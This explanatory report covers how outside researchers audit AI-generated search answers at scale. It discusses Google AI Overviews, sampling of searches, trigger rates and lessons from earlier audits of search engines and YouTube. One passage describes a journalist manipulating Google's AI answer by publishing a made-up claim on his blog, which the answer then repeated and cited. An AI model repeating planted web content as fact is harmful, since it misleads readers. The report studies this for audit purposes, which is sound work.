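# Auditing AI-Generated Search Answers at Population Scale

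## What is an AI-generated search answer, and what would it mean to audit one at population scale?

An AI-generated search answer is a passage that a language model writes in reply to a search. For decades, search engines returned a ranked list of pages, and the person searching chose which to open and which to believe. Google began placing AI-written answers at the top of its results page in 2024, and several other companies now run search products that work the same way. This report uses "AI answer" for all such text, whether it appears above a list of links or replaces the list.

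Researchers outside these companies have started to test the answers. Trying a few dozen searches by hand is easy, but it is much harder to determine what billions of people are reading, partly because of how the answers are generated and partly because outsiders do not know what those people searched for.

### How a search becomes an answer

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how Google produces an AI Overview, the answer it adds to its ordinary results page without the user asking for one. The account is based on Google's own descriptions, so it is probably right in outline but has little detail.

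The search engine first decides whether to generate an answer. Google shows an AI Overview when it expects one to improve on the normal results and has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It does not show one on topics it regards as sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing. Searches phrased as questions produce an answer far more often than keyword searches do.

If the decision is yes, the system gathers material. Google uses a method it calls "query fan-out", which breaks a complicated question into narrower searches and runs them at the same time. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants a light laptop with a long battery life that can also edit video. The system could run a separate search for each requirement. Robby Stein, a Google vice president, credits the method with leading people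 to sites they might not have discovered otherwise (quoted in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide*, 2026). Query fan-out may also help explain why 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited in the study by Xu and colleagues did not appear in the first-page results for the same search.

One of Google's Gemini language models then writes the text. It draws on the retrieved pages as well as what it learned in training, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Google's ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, also contribute to the answer.

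Finally, the system attaches citations, which are meant to let a reader trace every claim to a particular page. Google relies heavily on these citations when it argues that the answers are reliable. Errors can occur at any of these steps. The search may find a bad page, the model may misread a good one, or the link may point to a page on a related but different subject. An outsider normally sees only the finished answer and has to infer from it where an error occurred.

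### The products, their reach and the models behind them

The AI Overview is the product people see without choosing to, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise a machine wrote it. AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as having its own tab beside Images and Videos, accepting follow-up questions, and replying in prose with supporting links instead of a ranked list. ChatGPT search is a function of OpenAI's chatbot, which always replies but does not always search the web first.

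Google said that AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put AI Mode above one billion. ChatGPT search has about 159 million monthly users in the EU alone, well over the 45 million at which the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, can put extra duties on a search engine. These figures are all the companies' own counts of people and don't measure how many answers each person saw.

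Google's two products, AI Overviews and AI Mode, are also becoming harder to tell apart. Pichai said that Google had joined them into "one seamless Search experience", and Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes ordinary search as merging with both. Someone may read an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, so an audit that records only the first answer would miss the rest. AI Mode searches are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, so a sample of short keyword searches represents them poorly.

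*Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default in AI Mode since November 12, 2026, and that Google also uses it for the hardest AI Overview questions. Some other model presumably writes the easier AI Overviews. Models have changed faster for paying subscribers, who got Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 (Schwartz, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon rolling out in Google AI Mode & Gemini*) and Gemini 4 Carbon in early November. Gemini 4 Neon followed on December 3, and subscribers could pick it from a menu beside Hydrogen (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*). Counting Hydrogen, AI Mode gained four models in under eight weeks, and two people who type the same question on the same day may now get answers from different ones.

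### Why the answers are hard to test

Such turnover makes findings go out of date sooner. Xu and colleagues collected their answers in March and April 2026, months before Gemini 4 reached Search. It also makes comparisons over time harder to interpret. Hydrogen became the default two days into a core update, a broad revision of how Google ranks pages, so a tester who noticed a difference between early and late November could not say which of the two changes had caused it. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in mid-November that Google had stopped showing the model's name at the top of AI Mode, which removed one clue to which model was in use.

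Two identical searches made seconds apart may produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted in 2026. Suppose a search produces a wrong answer one time in five. A tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing no error, while one who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. Running many different searches once each can still give a fair estimate of the average error rate, but it cannot show that any one search will always produce an accurate answer.

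Google does not publish the rules that determine when an AI Overview appears, and it can change them without notice. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 searches across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025. The share of Covid searches that returned an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Because the wording of the searches had not changed, the increase must have come from Google's side. *The Rise of AI Search* links it to the change of US administration in January 2025 and describes the shift as coming "almost overnight". That is an inference, since two rounds of collection in different years cannot date a change so closely, and AI answers became more common on every topic in the same period.

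An AI answer can also replace the list of sources that a reader would otherwise compare. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, searched for the date of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and read in the AI Overview that there were no credible reports that Hogan had died. According to The Star, he noticed the error because the search results were still there, with a Daily Mail headline about the death directly below the overview. Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results in every category of information they examined, and they describe the change as a move from choosing among sources to reading a single answer "delivered in one voice". Readers of a single answer usually have to go looking for disagreements that they might have spotted in a list.

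### What an external audit is

An external audit is a systematic test of a system by people who do not own it and cannot see inside it. It is systematic because the testers first decide which searches to run, how to record the results and how to grade them, then treat every search alike. For example, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 searches over 40 days, each from a fresh browser with no history, and recorded the results. The Punwasi anecdote is a good reason to carry out an audit but is not itself an audit.

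A company's own testers have large advantages over outsiders because they can inspect the model, try a change before release, and consult logs of what real people asked and saw. But the company also chooses what to measure and what to publish, and readers cannot check the result.

Benchmarks pose a different problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and developers often run one on a bare model with no search engine attached, which tests only a component of the product. Google's analysis of Gemini 3 found that the model gave incorrect information 28% of the time. When the startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for The New York Times in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3, it judged 9% of the answers wrong. The testers were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but Google told the newspaper that the search product is more accurate than Gemini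 on its own. Search can also introduce errors, because a model that reads search results can be misled by a web page published yesterday, which a bare model would not see.

### What "population scale" means

A population-scale finding describes what all users of a product see, regardless of how many searches were tested. A few thousand searches could support such a finding if they represented what people search for, but even several million might not if they all came from one unusual source.

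The Oumi test shows how much a population estimate depends on how the sample is extrapolated. Oumi ran 4,326 searches. The Star applied the result to Google's volume of more than 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, which at a 9% error rate gives about 51 million wrong answers. This calculation is only right if every search brings up an AI answer. In the data of Xu and colleagues only 13.7% did, which would reduce the total to about 7 million an hour. This smaller number is no more trustworthy, because it comes from trending searches, which are not typical either. Oumi's questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI built. A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, objected that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Google has an obvious interest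 in saying so, but the objection to the method is correct.

A sound estimate would go through the different kinds of search separately:

wrong answers shown = sum over all kinds of search of (number of searches × share that bring up an AI answer × share of those answers that are wrong)

Written this way, the formula gives a lot of weight to a small error rate on a very common question and none to a terrible answer to a question that nobody asks.

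This is why exposure, meaning how often real people see a given answer or kind of answer, matters so much. Aral and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the share of their test searches that returned an AI answer. That share is a trigger rate, and turning it into exposure also requires knowing how many people make each search.

### From a search to a harm

Several steps separate a search from any harm it leads to. Only some searches bring up an AI answer, only some of those answers are wrong, biased or manipulated, only some readers believe them, and only some of those readers act on them and come to harm. Each step needs its own measurement. Counting searches requires search logs or a good substitute, and finding out which searches bring up an AI answer requires running them. Grading the answers requires a standard of truth. Automated searches can't show whether readers believe an answer,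 so measuring belief requires studying people, and evidence of harm has to come from what happened to them afterwards. An error rate of 9% therefore does not mean that 9% of readers are misinformed, let alone harmed.

Audits of the answers themselves check for accuracy, bias and susceptibility to manipulation. An answer is accurate if what it states is true. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, which a reader can confirm in a newspaper from the next day.

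An answer has source support if the pages it cites contain what it states, whether or not the statement is true. The Marley answer linked to a Facebook page that did not mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. In another of Oumi's cases, the AI Overview cited the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction. An answer can also be true even if none of its links support it.

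Bias is a consistent lean in what the answers cite, include or leave out. Aral and colleagues mention a search for "beneficial effects of nicotine", for which Google's AI listed improved mood, improved concentration, reduced appetite and reduced muscle tension. Even if every item on such a list were accurate, a reader who saw nothing about addiction would get a lopsided picture. One such answer is weak evidence of bias, because detecting a consistent lean requires many answers and some standard for what a balanced answer would contain.

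Susceptibility to manipulation is how easily an outsider can change an answer by changing what is on the web. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google put him at the top of its own list and cited his win. The answer was false, though it probably hurt nobody, and it had excellent source support because it repeated exactly what was on the page. Adriance replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", which may well be true for hot dogs. But that is a claim about exposure, and Google owns the logs that could confirm it.

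## What did earlier audits of search engines and recommenders find, and how did they work?

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing, and other researchers later applied it to hiring. In a typical hiring study, researchers write two equally strong résumés, put the name Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, randomly choose which employer receives which, and count the replies. A consistent gap in replies must come from the names. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing online platforms in a similar way.

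American Airlines owned SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Its staff learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and adjusted the ranking to favour American's flights. Agents and rival airlines noticed because the top flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Anyone who looked at one search at a time might have missed a subtler bias.

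### Five designs

In 1984, US regulators ordered that anyone who asked could see the criteria SABRE used to rank flights. Sandvig and colleagues call an audit based on this kind of disclosure a code audit. They doubt it would reveal much beyond rules that somebody wrote down. Companies treat their code as a trade secret, publishing it helps spammers, and what a ranking system does depends on the data that goes into it. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did.

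Researchers can also ask users what they saw. A survey doesn't disturb the platform and covers people's ordinary use of it, but people misremember, and they may not want to discuss their health or their debts. Surveys also make it hard to identify causes. If poorer users report worse search results, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. Sandvig and colleagues suggested using screenshots or browser plug-ins instead of relying on users' memory, and most later studies of real users did this.

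In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and saves the responses. A journalist at The Atlantic did this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres, including "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas". Scraping is good for finding out what a platform contains, but it is less informative about what people see, because no real user behaves like the program. It also cannot isolate causes, because it involves no controlled variation.

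A sock puppet is an automated account or browser that imitates a user. This design is the closest to the résumé study, because the researchers invent the user and can change one trait at a time. They can also give a puppet traits that real people are reluctant to disclose, such as being HIV-positive. But the results apply to the invented user, and the audit doesn't measure how many real people resemble that user.

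Sandvig and colleagues were most hopeful about crowdsourced audits, in which paid or volunteer testers run assigned searches and hand over the results. One reason was that they feared automated testing broke US computer-crime law, and they thought it absurd that a person could lawfully do what a program could not. Testers can run the same search from real accounts and locations, but because the searches are assigned, the results don't show how often people would make them unprompted.

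### How much results differ between users

Much of the early work on search tested for a "filter bubble", the writer Eli Pariser's term for personalised results that hide whatever an algorithm predicts a user won't want. Pariser showed that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests while others got travel agencies.

Anecdotes like this are hard to interpret, because two people can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, lists several of these reasons. The search engine updates its index between searches, its data centres hold slightly different copies of that index, and it runs experiments on its users. Google also let one search affect the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii"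 and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters saw branches in Hawaii. The effect lasted about ten minutes, so the researchers waited eleven minutes between searches.

They used paired controls to account for the remaining noise. They hired 200 Google users and 100 Bing users through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had each participant's browser run the same 80 searches through a relay server. Whenever a search came through, the server also ran it from two new accounts with almost no history. The two accounts should have received identical pages, so any difference between them was noise. If the two controls differed in 5% of results, for example, and a real user differed from a control in 15%, only the extra 10% would count as personalisation.

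Measured this way, personalisation affected 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, and it was weaker near the top of the page. On Google, results for shops and political topics varied most, and results for factual questions such as "what is gout" varied least. Hannák and colleagues read through the most personalised Google results and found that most of the differences were related to location.

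To identify causes, the researchers then built sock puppets that differed in a single trait. The gender test used one male account, one "other" account and two female accounts, the second of which was the control. Each account made 120 searches a day for 30 days. The researchers compared the lists of results using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results that two lists share by the number that appear in either, and Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the order of two lists agrees.

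Hannák and colleagues found that on Google and Bing in 2012 and 2013, only being logged in and searching from a different place measurably changed search results, while age, gender, browser and browsing history did not. In the most direct test, ten accounts on each search engine ran news searches 24 times a day and clicked only on one assigned news site. After a month, that site ranked about as high for them as for an account that had never clicked on any result. The researchers warned that these findings might not last.

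They also found by accident that nine of the 22 machines they had rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received results with British web addresses. Google apparently had the wrong location on file for that block of internet addresses. An auditor who used those nine machines to represent Americans would have collected pages meant for Britain.

### What Google showed and what people clicked

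In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) tested whether search results differed between users and whether they leaned politically, which can happen even when everyone sees the same results. They recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. The participants installed a browser extension that collected results pages from their computers. To measure political lean, the researchers scored each website by how often registered Republicans and registered Democrats had shared its links on Twitter.

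"Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search" found little evidence of a filter bubble. Results lower on the page leaned further left than those at the top, so Google's ranking moved the average to the right. The lean also varied with the search and the type of result. However, the paper scored each site by its audience, so a newspaper that mostly Democrats share counts as left-leaning regardless of what it prints.

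A companion paper, *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018), appears to use the same 187 people and explains how the extension separated personalisation from noise. The extension ran every search twice at the same moment, once in an ordinary browser window and once in an incognito window, which does not use the person's cookies. Both searches came from the same computer in the same place, so the incognito page served as the control. The extension searched for 21 political terms and the suggestions that Google offered for each, and collected 15,337 pairs of pages. People who were logged in to Google accounts got more personalised results, as in the earlier study. Only 22% of participants, or about 41 people, viewed Trump positively, so the sample offers little evidence about his supporters.

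Because the researchers had chosen the search terms, the paired searches could not show what participants looked up in their own time. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used an extension that saved the Google results pages people saw during everyday use around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. It also recorded which results they followed and which other websites they visited. Nature published the study in 2023. The published analysis covers 102,114 results pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023). The numbers below come from the preprint, whose samples were slightly larger.

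| | Shown by Google | Followed from Google | All browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap, 2018 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| Partisan gap, 2020 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.134 |
| Unreliable news, 2018 | 2.05% | 2.36% | 3.03% |
| Unreliable news, 2020 | 0.72% | 2.03% | 1.86% |

The partisan gap measures how far apart the news encountered by the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat was, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 2020 gap of 0.037 is about the difference between The Washington Post and The New York Times. In both years, Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, but they differed more in what they clicked and most in what they read across the web. The small differences in what Google showed them largely disappeared once Robertson and colleagues controlled for what people had typed. The percentages for unreliable news are harder to compare across a row because the first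 column counts results pages with at least one unreliable site.

The participants were volunteers on desktop computers, and people who agree to such close monitoring may be unusual. But Google's results would have looked more partisan than they were if judged from a click log alone, and a test with invented users would not have captured real users' clicks.

### Whether a biased ranking changes minds

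A results page can also sway people when they all see the same results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five experiments in two countries in which biased rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The researchers disguised the bias in some rankings so well that participants showed no awareness of it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as part of a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%.

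These percentages are easy to misread. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) explains the calculation, using experiments on topics other than elections. In one experiment, people without strong beliefs about artificial intelligence read a short case for it and a short case against it, then chose a side. They then spent up to 15 minutes using Kadoodle, an imitation of Google with 30 real web pages. One group saw the most favourable pages first, a second saw the most hostile first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. Afterwards everyone chose again. In the two biased groups, the number who took the side their ranking favoured rose from 124 to 155. That is a 25% increase, but the 31 additional people were about 13% of the 246 who saw a biased ranking. The corresponding increases were 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether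 people are born gay.

The experiments are good evidence that the order of results can influence undecided people, at least for a few minutes and with nothing else to read, but not that Google ranks pages this way. Epstein also led all three studies, so replications by unconnected teams would carry more weight. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a related set of experiments, is closer to AI answers because it tested biased answer boxes above search results and a simulation of Amazon's Alexa that gave only a single spoken answer.

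### The dispute over YouTube

A recommender chooses what to show people who have not searched for anything. YouTube's recommender fills the homepage and the sidebar beside each video. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", and former viewers of extremist videos described being drawn in step by step.

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) by following individual users through more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media and three communities: the Intellectual Dark Web, whose members discuss topics such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views; the Alt-lite, who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them; and the Alt-right, who promote them. Among people who had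 commented on a few Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on the Alt-lite and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. Media channels never accounted for more than 6%. The comments show that people moved towards the extreme but don't show what led them there.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommender itself by collecting more than two million video recommendations and about 10,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019. They simulated a viewer who starts at a random channel and follows five recommendations at random. From an Alt-lite channel, about one such walk in 25 reached the Alt-right through recommended channels, compared with about one in 2,000 through recommended videos. The simulated viewer had no viewing history, and the researchers acknowledged that personalised recommendations might look completely different.

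*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that tests without a watch history probably underestimate the problem, because real recommendations depend on what a person has watched. It therefore trains sock puppets by having them watch videos first. Several audits of this kind found that anyone who blindly followed the recommendations would get ideologically biased videos.

Studies of real viewers suggested the opposite. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched in the second half of 2020 and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Only 3% of those who did not already subscribe to an "alternative" or extremist channel watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it. A small group of people who had expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment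 did most of the viewing of these channels. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. The "alternative" category was broad, and Joe Rogan's show alone made up 11.8% of visits to it.

The findings disagree partly because the two methods measured different things. The puppets and simulated walks measured where the recommendations led someone who clicked on whatever YouTube offered, while Chen and colleagues measured how often real people went there. Most people ignore most recommendations, so a path to extremist videos may exist even if hardly anybody takes it. If researchers train a puppet on a viewing history more extreme than any real person's, it may also get recommendations that no real viewer would get. A survey panel, on the other hand, may contain too few heavy viewers of extremist videos for researchers to learn much about them.

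The timing of the studies may also explain some of the difference. YouTube announced changes in 2019 to reduce recommendations of borderline content, and claimed that watch time from such recommendations fell by half. Researchers can no longer test the recommender as it was in 2018. Chen and colleagues started recording in 2020, and they point out that the people most open to radicalisation may already have been radicalised by then.

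Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined sock puppets with viewing logs in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, arguing that neither method alone could show how the recommender affects what people watch. A puppet that ends up with partisan videos proves little unless we know what the person it imitates would have watched anyway. A viewing log records what people watched but not what YouTube offered them.

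They began with the browsing records of 87,988 people from 2021 and 2022 and selected 125 real viewing histories, 93 of them from viewers who watched mostly far-right news. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had no reason to treat them differently. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third took a random one from the sidebar, and the fourth took a random one from the homepage. The researchers subtracted:

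user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what a recommendation-following bot watched

For all three rules, the recommendations were on average less partisan than the person's own viewing. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The videos did not become more extreme as a bot kept following recommendations. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

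This is the best evidence of the three on what the recommender was doing, though it covers only the years after the 2019 changes. The experiment compares a real person's viewing with that of bots following YouTube's recommendations. Even with more bots, it could not show what that person would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. The person's viewing presumably included recommended videos, and years of recommendations may have helped form the tastes that Hosseinmardi and colleagues count as the user's own.

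### What carries over to written answers

Auditors can use paired controls for AI answers too, and need them more than they did for ranked lists. Google can give two different answers to the same search made seconds apart, so an auditor who compares Texas with Ohio, or October with November, first has to know how much two identical searches differ. One duplicate search gives only a rough estimate of this difference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated each of their experiments two or three times on average, because YouTube recommended different videos even to accounts with identical histories.

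An auditor also has to hold locations fixed and check which location the search engine assigns to each machine. The case for testing with a fresh browser, as Xu and colleagues did with AI Overviews, is weaker. Hannák and colleagues found that a user's history hardly mattered, but they studied lists of links more than a decade ago, and someone would have to repeat the experiment on written answers.

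An auditor who goes looking for terrible AI answers can prove that they exist, just as the simulated walks on YouTube proved that a path to the Alt-right existed. The most direct evidence of how many people see those answers comes from recording real users' screens, as Robertson and colleagues did. Their records of clicks would be less useful today, because a person who believes an AI answer may close the page without clicking on anything.

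The scoring methods used in earlier search audits do not carry over to the text of AI answers. Apart from the experiments on opinion, the search studies above mostly treated the results page as a list of links. Lists of links are easy to compare, and once a website has a score for partisanship or reliability, a computer can apply it to hundreds of thousands of pages with almost no extra work. Robertson and colleagues acknowledged that their scores could not detect an unreliable article on a reliable site. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson also sorted the parts of each page into 14 types, such as news cards and answer boxes, but left the content of those boxes to later research. An auditor can still score the links that an AI answer cites, but this measures only its sources, and somebody has to read the text and judge what it claims.

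Google answered some questions directly before it had AI Overviews, and some of those answers were bad. Robertson and colleagues mention answer boxes that listed US presidents as active members of the Ku Klux Klan and addressed whether Barack Obama was planning a coup. The early audits had little means of catching such errors. Hannák and colleagues recorded any box without a main link, such as a dictionary definition, under a fixed label like "Dictionary", so two users who were shown different definitions would have counted as having seen the same result.

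## Which searches should be tested, and how does a sample stand for billions of searches?

An auditor has to decide which searches to test before grading any answers. The ideal list would be a random sample of all the searches people made on the search engine over some period. A search made a million times would be a million times as likely to be drawn as one made once. The auditor would run the sampled searches, grade any AI answers that appeared, and take an unweighted average of the grades.

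The list of searches to test could be fairly short, because the margin of error of a random sample depends on how many answers are in it, and hardly at all on how many exist. If an auditor drew 4,326 AI answers at random and found 9% of them wrong, the true error rate would very probably lie between 8.1% and 9.9%, whether the search engine had written five million answers or five trillion. Pollsters survey whole countries on the same principle. But it only works if the sample is random, and outsiders don't have the full set of answers to draw from.

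### Why search companies keep their logs private

*ORCAS* (Craswell, Campos and colleagues, 2020) gives privacy as one of two reasons why so few search logs are public. People search for their own names and addresses, and a series of searches by the same person can reveal who that person is. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 659,000 users, after removing the explicit identifiers. Outsiders could still identify some of the users, and AOL withdrew the data. According to *Privacy Preserving Web Query Log Publishing* (Milani Fard, 2012), the scandal made companies reluctant to give researchers even anonymised logs.

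The other reason search companies don't publish their logs is commercial. The company with the most search traffic in a country knows the most about what people there want. Publishing its logs would help competitors, as well as website owners who want to rank higher.

External auditors therefore use lists that somebody compiled for another purpose, or write their own.

### The substitutes and their slants

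Google publishes a list of surging searches on its Trending Now page, and Xu and colleagues took their searches from Google's trends data. In *GoogleTrendArchive*, Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved this page every day for over a year and collected 7.6 million surges from 125 countries. A search appears on the page when its volume jumps above the level Google predicted, so a search that millions of people make at a steady rate may never appear. Google gives volumes only in broad bands such as "500+" or "100K+" and doesn't explain how it groups related searches.

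Sport dominates trending searches. Urman and colleagues labelled the 50 biggest trends in each of 20 countries by hand, and sport made up 50–80% of them in most countries. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 51.4% of searches were about sport, 14.9% about entertainment and only 0.5% (278 searches) about health. Xu and colleagues consider trending searches a useful proxy for what people look up, but acknowledge that these searches may not reflect Google's full traffic, particularly rare searches and those unrelated to the news.

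ORCAS, the dataset that Craswell and colleagues released, is better for everyday searches. They took 26 months of Bing logs, ending in January 2020, and kept only searches by English speakers in the United States that led to a click on one of 3.2 million selected web pages. They also dropped pornography, hate speech, and any search that fewer than a certain number of people had typed. This left 10.4 million different searches.

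Each filter removes something an auditor might care about. A person who searches for an unusual combination of symptoms may be the only one to use those words, so ORCAS won't contain the search. ORCAS also predates ChatGPT and almost all of the Covid pandemic. Most importantly, it lists each search once without recording how often people made it, so "weather" counts the same as an obscure question about whales. Craswell and colleagues point out that more popular searches tend to be linked to more pages, so the number of linked pages could be a rough substitute for the missing counts. *ORCAS-I* (2022) describes a version with two million of the searches labelled by the person's aim, such as finding information or reaching a particular website.

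Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used ORCAS to study pregnancy and baby care because these topics draw steady searches but rarely trend. They account for only 0.05% of the surges in the archive of Urman and colleagues. Their share of ORCAS is also small, about 0.09%, but that amounts to 9,516 searches, which was plenty to sample from.

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, pairs real, anonymised questions from Google searches with a Wikipedia page from the top five results, so that people can mark the answer on the page. This pairing favours questions that an encyclopaedia can answer. MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection, has a similar slant. Craswell and colleagues found that 39.4% of the MS MARCO searches they examined began with "what", compared with 3.5% in ORCAS.

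Benchmark questions need not come from searches. Oumi used SimpleQA, which tests language models on difficult facts. It is useful to auditors because every question comes with an answer to grade against. Requiring such an answer, however, excludes much of what people ask a search engine, such as how to calm a crying baby or which laptop to buy.

Donated search histories show how often the people who donate them make each search. The browser-extension studies of Google Search in 2018 and 2020 relied on donated histories, as does the Pew Research Center's panel of American web users. But a few hundred volunteers make few searches on any one dangerous subject, and people who are embarrassed by their searches may be less willing to volunteer.

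Finally, researchers can themselves write the searches they are worried about. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, asked Google "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" for every member of the US Congress and every runner-up. Hu and colleagues rewrote 157 yes-or-no questions in neutral, positive and negative versions. For "Can infants have juice?", the other versions asked whether juice was safe and whether it was unsafe. Searches written by researchers are good for testing a particular fear or the effect of a single word, but they don't show how many people ask the question.

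### How much the choice matters

The trigger rate, which is the share of searches that bring up an AI answer, is the easiest thing to measure about AI Overviews, because nobody has to judge whether the text is true. Researchers have still arrived at figures between 8% and 95%:

| Searches tested | Study | Date | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending searches | Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 8.1% |
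| Trending searches | Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Amazon shopping searches | Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 17.4% |
| ORCAS | Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Nine sources, mostly questions | Aral and colleagues | 2025, US only | 67% |
| Natural Questions, cut down to keywords | Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 76.5% |
| Pregnancy and baby-care questions | Hu and colleagues | April 2025 | 84% |
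| Natural Questions | Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 86.2% |
| Complex questions from Reddit | Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 94.6% |

The figures from Xu and colleagues and from Aral and colleagues are 53 percentage points apart. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because the sampling errors are only about 0.3 points either way for Xu and 0.9 for Aral. Differences between research teams are not the main explanation either. Grossman and colleagues ran all their tests with the same search tool within a two-week period, and their results cover nearly the whole range.

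Much of the gap comes from the share of searches that were questions. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 64.7% of searches that began with a question word and 9.5% of the rest, but such questions made up only 7.6% of their sample. In Aral and colleagues' sample, 7,560 of the 11,372 searches (66%) were questions. Almost nine-tenths of their searches came from three collections: Natural Questions, MS MARCO and a set of questions from Quora. The Quora set doesn't consist of searches, since people post questions there for other users to answer.

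A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Keep the two trigger rates that Xu and colleagues measured, but apply them to the mix of searches that Aral and colleagues used:

0.66 × 64.7% + 0.34 × 9.5% ≈ 46%

Changing the mix alone raises the trigger rate from 13.7% to 46%, about three-fifths of the way to 67%. The calculation is approximate because Xu and colleagues identified questions by their first word, while Aral and colleagues used a language model to sort them. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in topics, dates and other aspects of the samples.

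The higher trigger rate for questions must come mostly from what people want to know, and only partly from how they word it. When Grossman and colleagues had a language model turn Natural Questions into keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call", the trigger rate fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Someone who types the name of a football club, by contrast, probably wants the score or the club's website. Aral and colleagues found that in the seven countries they tested in both years, the 2025 trigger rate was 74% for questions, 45% for statements and 15% for navigational searches, which are attempts to reach a particular site.

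How often an AI Overview appears also varies with the first word of the question. In the data from Xu and colleagues, one appeared for 84.3% of searches that began with "how", 47.9% of those that began with "who" and 39.8% of those that began with "did". Among searches that were not questions, one appeared for 3.4% of those with two words and 38.7% of those with six or more.

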